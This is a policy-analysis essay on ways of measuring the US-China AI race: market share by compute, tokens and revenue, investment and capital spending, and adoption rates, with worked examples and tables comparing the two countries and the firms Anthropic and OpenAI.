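Many customers buy a cheaper model instead of the most capable one because it meets their needs. Some American officials therefore judge the AI race by market share, the portion of all sales or use that goes to one side's products. They have defined winning more clearly than most. But the US has already passed its target by some calculations of market share and is far short of it by another.

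### The White House's definition

In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said the race covered the whole technology stack and that the US should get most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* quotes him as saying "the metric is market share".

David Sacks had already given a threshold in a speech on 10 June 2025, which MeriTalk reported. He said the US would have won if American technology made up, say, 80% of "global compute" in five years. At an event in Pittsburgh, he applied the same figure to American companies' share of the AI market. If Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, had 80% instead, he said, "we did something very, very wrong" (Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*).

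Unlike "dominance", this target has a number and a date, mid-2030. It also suits companies that sell abroad. Microsoft, which sells abroad at several layers of the AI stack, told Congress in *Winning the AI race* that the US needs diffusion as well as innovation to win. But Sacks used one number for two quantities that can differ widely, the world's compute and companies' sales.

### Choosing what to count

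Suppose an American retailer downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on Nvidia chips in an Ohio data centre to answer customers' questions. Whether this counts toward the American or the Chinese share depends on the layer being measured.

| What the analyst counts | Whose share rises |
|---|---|
| Chip design | The US (Nvidia) |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| Data centres | The US |
| Tokens, by the model's maker | China (Alibaba) |
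| Revenue from the model | Nobody's, because the retailer downloaded it free |
| Applications | The US |

The manufacturing row would look much the same for almost any AI service, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

Analysts also have to choose whether to count machines by location or by who owns or runs them. In 2025 the US agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of American chips, most of which American companies would run. According to a summary of an interview in TBPN Digest (2025), Krishnan counted this as a gain in American market share. Counting by location would credit the same chips to the UAE.

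A market share target can be easy or impossible to reach, depending on the territory it covers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that Chinese firms have a protected home market. If China made up 10% of world demand and bought only Chinese products, American firms would need 89% of sales everywhere else to reach an 80% share of the world market. If China made up 20%, they would need every sale outside China.

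The opposite problem is that the US uses so much AI that it could come close to 80% of world compute with data centres on its own soil, even if no other country adopted American technology. That would fit Sacks's words but not achieve Krishnan's aim of getting most of the world onto the American stack.

### Why tokens and dollars disagree

Krishnan suggested counting tokens, though Axios called this "much easier said than done", especially for Chinese models. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* calls tokens the "language and currency of the new AI order". They differ from an ordinary currency, though, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another.

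In this example, country A's models process most of the world's tokens but charge a tenth of country B's price.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 60 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $10 |
| Revenue | $60 million | $400 million |
| Share of tokens | 60% | 40% |
| Share of revenue | 13% | 87% |

Both countries could truthfully claim to lead the market. At these prices, A would need about 91% of all tokens to earn half the revenue.

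Revenue shares can also change when no customer switches supplier. If B halves its price and use stays the same, its revenue falls to $200 million and A's share rises from 13% to 23%. B appears to have lost ground, even though its customers are better off. Price cuts had a milder effect on Anthropic, which told investors that cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

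Neither tokens nor dollars measure how useful the work was. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens than one that reaches the same answer quickly, which raises its maker's share of tokens. Spending can also include waste. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand, but if true, that mistake would have been a noticeable part of Anthropic's revenue.

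### Who has the compute

Most published compute shares come from several Epoch AI datasets. In the most familiar figures, the US has nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute and China has just over 14%. *China vs US* (2026), the Dominican Republic Post's reprint of a September 2026 Al Jazeera article, uses these figures. They are close to Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, which was based on a list of large computer clusters and put China's share at 15%.

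*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the data, estimates that the list covers only 10–20% of global capacity, but considers the split between countries broadly right. Outsiders know least about China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published another estimate, which uses customs records and so does not depend on companies announcing their clusters. It puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses another Epoch AI dataset, on who owns the chips, and puts China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of electricity. Measuring by power gives a larger share to a country whose chips need more electricity for the same work.

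Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total of about 2 million, which would be 12% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. If the rest of China's compute is held fixed, its share could be as low as 9% under the low smuggling estimate or as high as 17% under the high one.

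Even the highest of these figures leaves the US far ahead. It is well past Sacks's 80% target if "American technology" means chips designed by US companies, but a few points short if it means compute located in the US. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. If China holds about 10% of compute and few Chinese chips have gone abroad, American designs must make up roughly 90% or more.

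A third way to measure market share is by who owns the compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the US is almost the same, but it covers a different set of chips, because the five companies have data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the US.

Counts of data centres are less useful. The US has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small server building counts as much as a giant AI site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

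### Whose models people use

China does much better in the best-known count of tokens, which comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers use many companies' models through one connection. In September 2026, the three models that processed the most tokens there came from the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent. Chinese models' share of the platform's tokens had risen from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures that the asset manager Evli cites.

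Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are winning customers on price. They can charge less partly because they had to learn to work with fewer chips. Chan describes one widely used design, mixture of experts, in which the model needs less compute because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

However, OpenRouter's users aren't typical. They're likely to care more about price than most customers do, because the service makes it easy to compare models and switch between them. Its count also leaves out everything people type into ChatGPT's own app and the tokens that large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, which makes American models look less popular than they are. But the count also excludes open-weight models that companies run on their own machines and most use inside China, which makes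 American models look more popular. Nobody knows the total, so it's impossible to say how far 48% is from the true share.

Downloads are the usual measure of an open-weight model's popularity, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models, displays a count for each one. The counts can show which open-weight models developers are trying, but not which country's AI the world relies on. A company can download the Chinese model Qwen once and use it to serve millions of customers, while an automated testing system may download one small model thousands of times just to run its tests. Developers also publish altered copies of popular models, so an analyst has to decide whether to count downloads of an American firm's version of Qwen for China or the US. Closed models have no downloads, so a ranking by this measure leaves out most of the strongest American products.

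The US has an enormous lead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, or 9% of the total for all eight firms. The gap between China's token share and revenue share is like the one in the worked example. If China had 48% of tokens and 9% of revenue in the same market, the average Chinese token would sell for about a ninth of the American price. This is only an illustration, because OpenRouter's customers and the eight firms' customers are different groups, but it shows that both shares can be right.

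Low revenue doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese AI has failed, because a government that wants cheap AI throughout its economy may not care whether model makers earn much from it. Revenue does matter to the firms, and *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* points out that they have struggled to earn money from models they give away.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud provider's cut

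Among firms that build frontier models, Anthropic now has the highest reported AI revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). If these two were the whole market, Anthropic would have 63% of it.

The comparison favors Anthropic because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which would be $80 if the provider kept $20. American accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on how each company sees its role,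 including whether it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service.

This is why reports of OpenAI's annual revenue differed by $20 billion within a few weeks. In September 2026 several outlets reported $70 billion. That figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so it counted partner sales in full. The lower figure, $50 billion, came from OpenAI's usual method and not from any loss of sales.

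The same adjustment narrows the gap in the third quarter. If partner sales made up the same portion of OpenAI's revenue throughout, counting them in full would raise the total from $10 billion to about $14 billion. Anthropic would still lead, with 55% of the two firms' combined revenue.

Both the $70 billion and the $50 billion are annualised figures, meaning revenue from a recent period projected over a full year. OpenAI didn't earn either amount in any year. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is well above what it earned over the past 12 months, and one unusually good month can distort the figure. Quarterly revenue is safer to compare.

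A firm's share also depends on which other firms the market includes. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and the two firms' combined total at $105 billion. It also cited an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. Anthropic therefore had 62% of the two firms' revenue, but about 37% of the industry's. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives a similar total, $177 billion, but this is what businesses spent on putting AI to use in 2026. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to present the market as large.

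The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller when measured in customers than in dollars. Neither company published full accounts until Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so analysts looked at customers' payments instead (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026). Many used data from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and manages expenses. According to Ramp, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. It led by 41% to 39% in May, but OpenAI was gaining again by August (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). Ramp's customers are American businesses that chose Ramp, so they don't represent the world or every kind of American firm. The count also gives a bakery with one subscription the same weight as a bank with 50,000.

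OpenAI almost certainly has far more individual users. Its ChatGPT app took in $1.7 billion through Apple's App Store alone in the 12 months to October 2025. But many people use ChatGPT without paying, and a person who asks it one question a week counts as much as a programmer whose agents run all day. User numbers are a better measure of how widely known a product is than of how much people depend on it. Even OpenAI now says more than half its revenue comes from businesses.

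### Whether selling chips to China raises American share

If market share is the goal, selling American chips to China looks like an easy way to gain it. Krishnan said in September 2025 that the White House was allowing some of these exports for the "very simple" reason that they would increase American market share (Whitford, *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share*, 2025). He also argued that every chip Nvidia sells in China deprives Huawei of revenue it could spend on better chips.

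Amodei had argued the opposite at the same event that afternoon. He said that even older American chips help Chinese laboratories improve their models, which compete with American models around the world. Amodei has an interest here, since those laboratories compete with his company, Anthropic. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes "deep rifts" over the question among people who all agreed that the US must win.

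Both men can be right, because they are talking about different layers. Selling chips to China raises America's share of the chip market immediately, but may lower its share of the model market later. Whether a sale helps America overall depends on the size of each effect.

Selling more chips to China would add little to American market share in chips for now. China has around a tenth of the world's AI compute, and American chips, including smuggled ones, already provide much of that. If Nvidia replaced every Chinese chip in the country, American chips' share of world compute would rise by less than ten percentage points, from about 90%. American firms could lose more market share in models than they would gain in chips. Chinese firms already process nearly half the tokens on OpenRouter, and more compute would let them serve more customers.

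Krishnan's argument about Huawei is harder to test because it concerns the future. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch attributes this mainly to American export controls, which restrict what Huawei needs to make more and better chips. If that's correct, extra revenue would help Huawei less than Krishnan supposes, because Huawei couldn't use it to buy what suppliers aren't allowed to sell.

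A better objection to Amodei is that a shortage of chips led Chinese laboratories to build efficient models, and their low prices now win them customers. This suggests that export controls had a downside for the US that their supporters didn't expect. But if the US sold the chips now, the laboratories would keep their efficient methods and have more compute, so the objection isn't a strong reason to sell.

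The administration has other aims that conflict with selling chips to China. In the speech that set the 80% target, Sacks also said he wanted a large gap in compute between the US and China, and every chip sold to China narrows that gap. The government has also required Nvidia and other chipmakers to give it a share of their revenue from sales to China. Axios points out that this leaves American companies with less money to build with. Sales also depend on Beijing, which told China's large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

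### Whether customers stay

A large market share is worth more if it lasts, and two things commonly help it last. One is a network effect, which makes a product more useful to each person as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. The other is a switching cost, which is the money, time and trouble it takes to move to another supplier.

Krishnan's argument relies on switching costs. He compares the American AI stack to Microsoft's Windows and Office, which became harder to leave the longer a company built its work around them. In his account, a country that has bought American hardware, adapted its models to it and written applications for those models will find it expensive to switch to Chinese equipment.

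Arbel and Tokson answer that customers treat AI models as interchangeable and that AI has few network effects, since one person's use of Claude doesn't make it much more useful to other people. They cite an internal memo in which a senior Google engineer wrote that Google had "no moat", meaning nothing to protect it from competitors, and that OpenAI didn't have one either. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments on both sides, since a firm might still protect its position through lower costs, faster answers or better agents.

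The record for models supports Arbel and Tokson. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had $9 billion of the two leading firms' $30 billion in annualised revenue, or 30%. By August its share was 62%. If switching costs were high, OpenAI should have kept much more of its lead. Few customers may have left OpenAI, and most of Anthropic's growth may have come from new spending, but in that case OpenAI's early lead did little to help it win new customers. Ramp's data also show businesses moving between the two firms as models and prices change.

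Anthropic seems to think its customers could switch to rivals. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company argues in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. This may be partly caution, since a prospectus has to warn investors about risks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to make switching harder. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a place in ChatGPT for businesses to store information about themselves, and Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's. A company that keeps its records and does its daily work in one of these products would have more to move than one that only sends requests to a model.

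Krishnan's argument is more convincing for chips. Developers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's CUDA system and would have to rewrite or adapt much of it for Huawei's chips. But a country that relies on American chips doesn't have to use American models, since the best Chinese open-weight models also run on Nvidia's hardware. American firms could keep most of the chip market for years and still lose much of the market for models.

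A lead can also last even if customers can leave freely. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which produces better AI. This would favour whichever firm earns the most, unless rivals can get the same compute with investors' money.

### Who leads by each version

The US leads by most versions of the measure, and China leads or comes close in some counts of model use.

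| Measure | Leader | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, by location | US | 72–75%, against 10–15% for China |
| Compute, by chip designer | US | Roughly 90% or more |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip |
| Revenue of eight leading AI firms | US | About 91%, against 9% for China |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, by country | Close | 48% for Chinese models in June 2026 |
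| Tokens on OpenRouter, by model | China | Top three places in September 2026 |
| Quarterly revenue, by firm | Anthropic | $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI |
| American business customers, by firm | Anthropic, narrowly | 41%, against 39% for OpenAI, in May 2026 |
| Individual users, by firm | Almost certainly OpenAI | No comparable count |

By Sacks's 80% threshold, the US has already won in chip design and model revenue, four years before his deadline. It is a few percentage points short on the location of compute and far short on its share of OpenRouter tokens. Krishnan's criterion, that most of the world uses American technology, is the hardest to check because nobody has a reliable count of which models people outside the US and China use.

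## Measuring funding and spending

Analysts also rank countries in AI by adding up the money that goes into it. The US comes first in every total they commonly use, but its total ranges from about 2 to 23 times China's, depending on whose money they count and over which years. Money is also only an input, and a country may spend more because it is ahead, because it is wasteful, or because its investors expect too much.

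### What the investment figures count

Private investment is the money that venture capital funds and other investors put into companies not listed on a stock exchange. Corporate investment also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Capital spending covers data centres and chips, whoever pays for them. State funding includes government investment funds, grants and contracts, and can overlap with the other three.

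Most published comparisons of private investment come from Stanford HAI, which uses the data firm Quid's database of deals. Quid counts private investment in AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. In 2025 these companies raised $344.7 billion worldwide, more than twice as much as in 2024.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
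| US | $285.9 billion | 1,953 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 161 |
| UK | $5.9 billion | 172 |

The US raised 23 times as much as China but had only 12 times as many newly funded companies, because a few very large deals made up much of the American total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised in the year. Companies in California raised $218 billion, while more than half of American states received less than $100 million each.

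Private investment figures leave out whatever a company pays for from its own profits. Google and Alibaba fund Gemini and Qwen this way, so neither model adds to its country's total. Companies also drop out of the count when they list on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the American total could fall in 2027 even if Anthropic raised more than ever.

Corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, but this figure overstates spending on research because it includes money that doesn't fund any. OpenAI's purchase of io, a hardware start-up, added $6.5 billion to the total, but the payment went to io's owners and not to new research.

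### Adding state money

China's government supports AI partly through guidance funds, which are state investment funds that seek a profit while serving official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into Chinese industry between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. Quid's figures don't account for this money, so they probably understate China's total.

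A fair correction has to use totals over many years. Since 2013, American AI companies have attracted $757.3 billion of private investment and Chinese companies $131.8 billion.

Private investment only: 757.3 / 131.8 = 5.7

With Chinese guidance funds: 757.3 / (131.8 + 184) = 2.4

The American government also spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Including this money raises the ratio only to 2.5.

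The corrected ratio is rough. The guidance funds' total starts 13 years before Quid's and ends two years earlier. Some money may also be counted twice, because Quid could have recorded private funding rounds that included a guidance fund. If Quid had already counted half of the $184 billion, the ratio would be 3.4. But the estimate also leaves out state money since 2023, and in March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other technologies.

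The guidance funds' $184 billion is 24 years of Chinese state funding, so it would be a mistake to add it all to China's $12.4 billion for 2025 and compare the total with one year of American private investment. That would cut the American lead to about 1.5 to 1. Spread evenly, the $184 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year, and adding that amount instead would leave the lead at 14 to 1.

The German broadcaster DW gives a better single-year figure, a projection that China's government and private sector together would spend nearly $100 billion on AI in 2025. That is eight times Quid's figure for China, but it covers far more than investors' stakes in start-ups, so a comparable American figure would also include capital spending.

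Even without state money, the US lead over China in private AI investment depends on which years are counted. The ratio was about 4 to 1 from 2013 to the end of 2024, but 23 to 1 in 2025. The US received 38% of its private AI investment since 2013 in that unusual year.

### Capital spending by cloud companies

Analysts usually estimate capital spending on AI by adding up the budgets of the largest cloud companies. Goldman Sachs, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *AI大战*, expected Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $100 billion or so it expected from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. By September, the bank had raised its American estimate to $800 billion and was forecasting $1.2 trillion for 2027, according to 新浪财经 (2026).

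Two of Goldman's own economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, consider such totals a poor measure of AI investment. Their August 2026 analysis, which 卜 summarises in *8000亿资本开支不是顶*, lists four faults:

1. The total omits private American companies and other listed ones.
2. It omits companies outside the US, especially in China and the rest of Asia.
3. It includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. The cloud companies were already spending over $150 billion a year before the boom.
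4. It credits the US with data centres that American companies build abroad.

Briggs and Dong's corrected estimate for 2026 is $1.019 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the US. The usual figure, then $794 billion, was about $200 billion too low for the world and about $200 billion too high for the US. On the corrected figures, 57% of the world's AI investment takes place in the US. To calculate that share, the economists used the locations of announced projects and assumed that about 70% of the American cloud companies' spending stays in the US. Companies sometimes cancel or move projects after announcing them.

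Growth rates for a single quarter can also mislead about whether China is catching up. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion), according to the investment bank Jefferies. That was 105% more than a year earlier, while the three largest American cloud businesses raised their spending by 88%. Over the previous four quarters together, however, Chinese spending grew by 30% and American spending by 76%.

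### What the same money buys in each country

A dollar buys more construction in China than in the US. Goldman estimates that by mid-2025 China had 60% as much data-centre capacity as the US, despite its companies' much smaller budgets. The bank says this is because Chinese data centres cost far less to build and the government leads much of the spending. The government plans to put 2 trillion yuan, or about $300 billion, into computing networks between 2026 and 2030.

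If the government spends that money evenly, it will add about $60 billion a year. China's total for 2026 would then be $160 billion, and the American lead would fall from 7.5:1 to about 4.7:1. The true ratio is probably between the two, because some of the state's money may pay for projects already in the cloud companies' budgets.

Data-centre capacity is a poor measure of AI compute because it includes buildings full of ordinary servers that run websites and store company records. Cheap construction also doesn't lower the price of advanced chips. China has 60% of America's data-centre capacity but only a seventh to a fifth of its AI compute.

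Suppose chips make up 60% of the cost of an American AI data centre and have the same price in China, where everything else costs half as much. A Chinese company would then pay 80 cents for what costs an American company a dollar. China's $100 billion would buy as much as $125 billion in the US, and the American lead would be 6 to 1 instead of 7.5 to 1. That Chinese advantage could disappear if Chinese companies had to pay smugglers' prices for Nvidia chips, or buy more Huawei chips to do the same work.

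### How much Anthropic and OpenAI have raised

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. That is nearly ten times what all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors in 2025.

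OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, which it announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). It raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

A company's valuation is the price of the latest shares sold multiplied by the number of shares in existence, not the amount of money the company has. The investors who set OpenAI's valuation in November bought less than 1% of the company. Anthropic's shares rose by 11% on Friday 4 December to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The rise added more than $160 billion to Anthropic's valuation, but it gave the company no money and did not improve its models.

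Much of the money returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of what OpenAI raised in February, and both supply it with compute. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which pays a cloud provider for compute, and the provider spends the money on Nvidia chips. The same $10 billion then counts as private investment, as capital spending and as revenue for Nvidia, so adding the three figures gives $30 billion of activity.

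### Losses and commitments

Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by one measure and $567 million by another. The larger figure, the net loss, includes an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more, and the company has to record the increase as a cost. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts such charges at $94 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss over nine months, so most of that loss reflects investors' rising valuation of Anthropic.

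The smaller figure, the operating loss, is a better guide to how the business is doing. Comparing it with OpenAI's requires counting the same costs for both companies. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out pay in shares, was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's adjusted result was a profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts OpenAI's pay in shares at $2.6 billion. Including it brings OpenAI's loss to about $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million.

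Anthropic is well ahead on either basis. Unlike revenue, losses in dollars don't depend on how each company counts sales through partners. However, OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's November filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years from 2027. The average of $60 billion a year is more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

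Anthropic can meet its commitments for now. At the end of September, before its share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and only $70 billion of its commitments falls due within 12 months. After that it will need much higher revenue or more money from investors. A large commitment shows that a company expects to grow and that its suppliers believe it will be able to pay, but either could be wrong.

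### Strength, waste or a bubble

Spending can rise without results rising with it. If one laboratory spends $10 billion on a model and another builds an equally good one for $1 billion, a ranking by funding puts the less efficient laboratory first. Investors can also create a bubble by paying prices that later profits can't justify, and funding figures are highest just before the bubble bursts.

Investors began to worry about this in the autumn of 2026. Technology shares fell sharply in early November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that markets stayed volatile before Anthropic's listing because investors doubted that such high valuations were justified. The listing, on 19 November, "failed to revive investor enthusiasm for the sector", according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*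 (2026). Dina reported that Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading. Will Hobbs, an investment manager whom Krudy quotes, thought the opening valuation was too high given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or Anthropic's protection from rivals.

The fall in share prices doesn't show that the US lost ground to China in AI. American models were just as capable the day after the fall as the day before. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, which also depends on things unrelated to capability, such as the two Oreskovic mentions: a change of leadership at Nvidia and public opposition to data centres. The fall does make raising money more expensive, which matters to companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars they don't yet have.

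Goldman Sachs estimates that the American cloud companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. The whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June, and the cloud companies receive only part of that. The bank also warned that the companies' growing need for financing could slow their spending, Sina Finance reported.

Jefferies thinks the American companies are more likely than the Chinese ones to have trouble recovering what they spend, because they depend more on selling access to closed models through their clouds. Alibaba and Tencent can also recover their costs by using AI to improve advertising and online shopping. Google and Meta can do the same with their advertising, so the contrast is weaker than Jefferies suggests.

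Defenders of the spending reply that compute bought now will support better models and more customers later. Anthropic's accounts give them some evidence. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts (Nolan). While demand exceeds supply, a company that reserves too little compute in advance has to buy the rest later at a higher price. If demand fell, Anthropic's long contracts would oblige it to pay for compute it couldn't use.

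A crash also wouldn't destroy the data centres. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many telecommunications companies went bankrupt, but the fibre-optic cables they had laid carried internet traffic for years afterwards. AI chips lose their value sooner because better ones replace them within a few years. A surplus of compute would help the US only if somebody used it quickly, perhaps after buying it cheaply from a bankrupt owner.

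Spending is therefore better evidence of who will have compute in the next few years than of who is ahead today. Capital spending is the most useful measure for this because it pays for machines. Valuations are the least useful because they can change by 10% in a day.

### Who leads, in total and per dollar

The US leads China on every total, though by very different margins.

| Measure | US lead over China |
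|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 23 to 1 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending, 2026 | About 7.5 to 1 |
| The same, with China's planned state spending on computing | About 4.7 to 1 |
| Private investment since 2013 | 5.7 to 1 |
| The same, with Chinese guidance funds | About 2.4 to 1 |

Which country gets more for its AI spending depends on whether the return is measured in compute or revenue. The US has between five and seven times China's AI compute, roughly in line with its lead in capital spending, so neither country clearly gets more compute per dollar. Leading American AI firms earn about ten times as much as their Chinese rivals, which gives the US a modest advantage in revenue per dollar of capital spending. These comparisons are imprecise because companies built up their compute over several years, and the firms that earn the revenue often don't build the data centres.

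China spends less than the US to reach a given level of capability, though the US gets there first. China's top model is about three months behind the best American one, or perhaps eight on private tests, although its cloud companies spend less than a seventh as much. Dividing test scores by dollars can't give an exact measure of this advantage, because the zero point on most capability scales is arbitrary. The comparison also favours China because a follower can copy the leader's successes without paying for the leader's failed experiments.

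Anthropic leads OpenAI in valuation and in its latest fundraising. For each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 cents, while OpenAI lost $1.09.

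## Measuring adoption and economic growth

Chips and models add little to a country's wealth until people use them. Some scholars therefore judge the AI race by diffusion and expect the winner to be the country whose factories, offices and hospitals adopt AI most widely. Others judge the race by the economic growth that adoption is supposed to bring. The leaders by these measures include countries that build no frontier models.

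### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses history to argue that adoption matters more than invention. Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which have uses in almost every industry and take decades to spread. He argues that the country that gains most from them is the one that adopts them most widely, whoever invented them. Historians often explain the rise of an economic power differently, by its dominance of a new industry in which it invents the main products and profits from exporting them. Ding thinks this explanation puts too much weight on invention.

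Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany led the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the US became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American firms' use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because its firms led in consumer electronics and memory chips. But American firms used computers in more industries, and Japan never caught up.

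Ding attributes the difference to skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to particular trades, and a few brilliant inventors can't replace them. The argument doesn't automatically favour China, because Ding found in earlier work that China ranked much lower in spreading technology than in innovation.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to policy. It says that American national security circles view AI competition as a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within a few years, and that the US is therefore preparing for the wrong race. It proposes an "AI diffusion marathon" and a national strategy for it.

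Ding's history covers only three cases, and AI may differ from the earlier technologies in ways that matter. American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to get half their power from electric motors, partly because they had to rebuild around them, whereas a person can start using a chatbot in a minute. Electricity also couldn't do the research that improved it, but believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to do so, and if they are right, Ding's history is a poor guide to AI.

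### Adoption rates and numbers of users

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted adoption rates, which measure the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) during a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the UAE first at 70.1% and Singapore second at 63.4%. The US is 21st at 31.3%, and the world average is 17.8%.

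Multiplying each rate by the number of people in that age group gives the number of users. The populations below are rounded.

| Country | Adoption rate, early 2026 | People aged 15–64 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 70.1% | 9 million | 6 million |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 4.4 million | 3 million |
| US | 31.3% | 220 million | 69 million |
| India | 17.6% | 990 million | 174 million |
| China | 16.4% | 975 million | 160 million |

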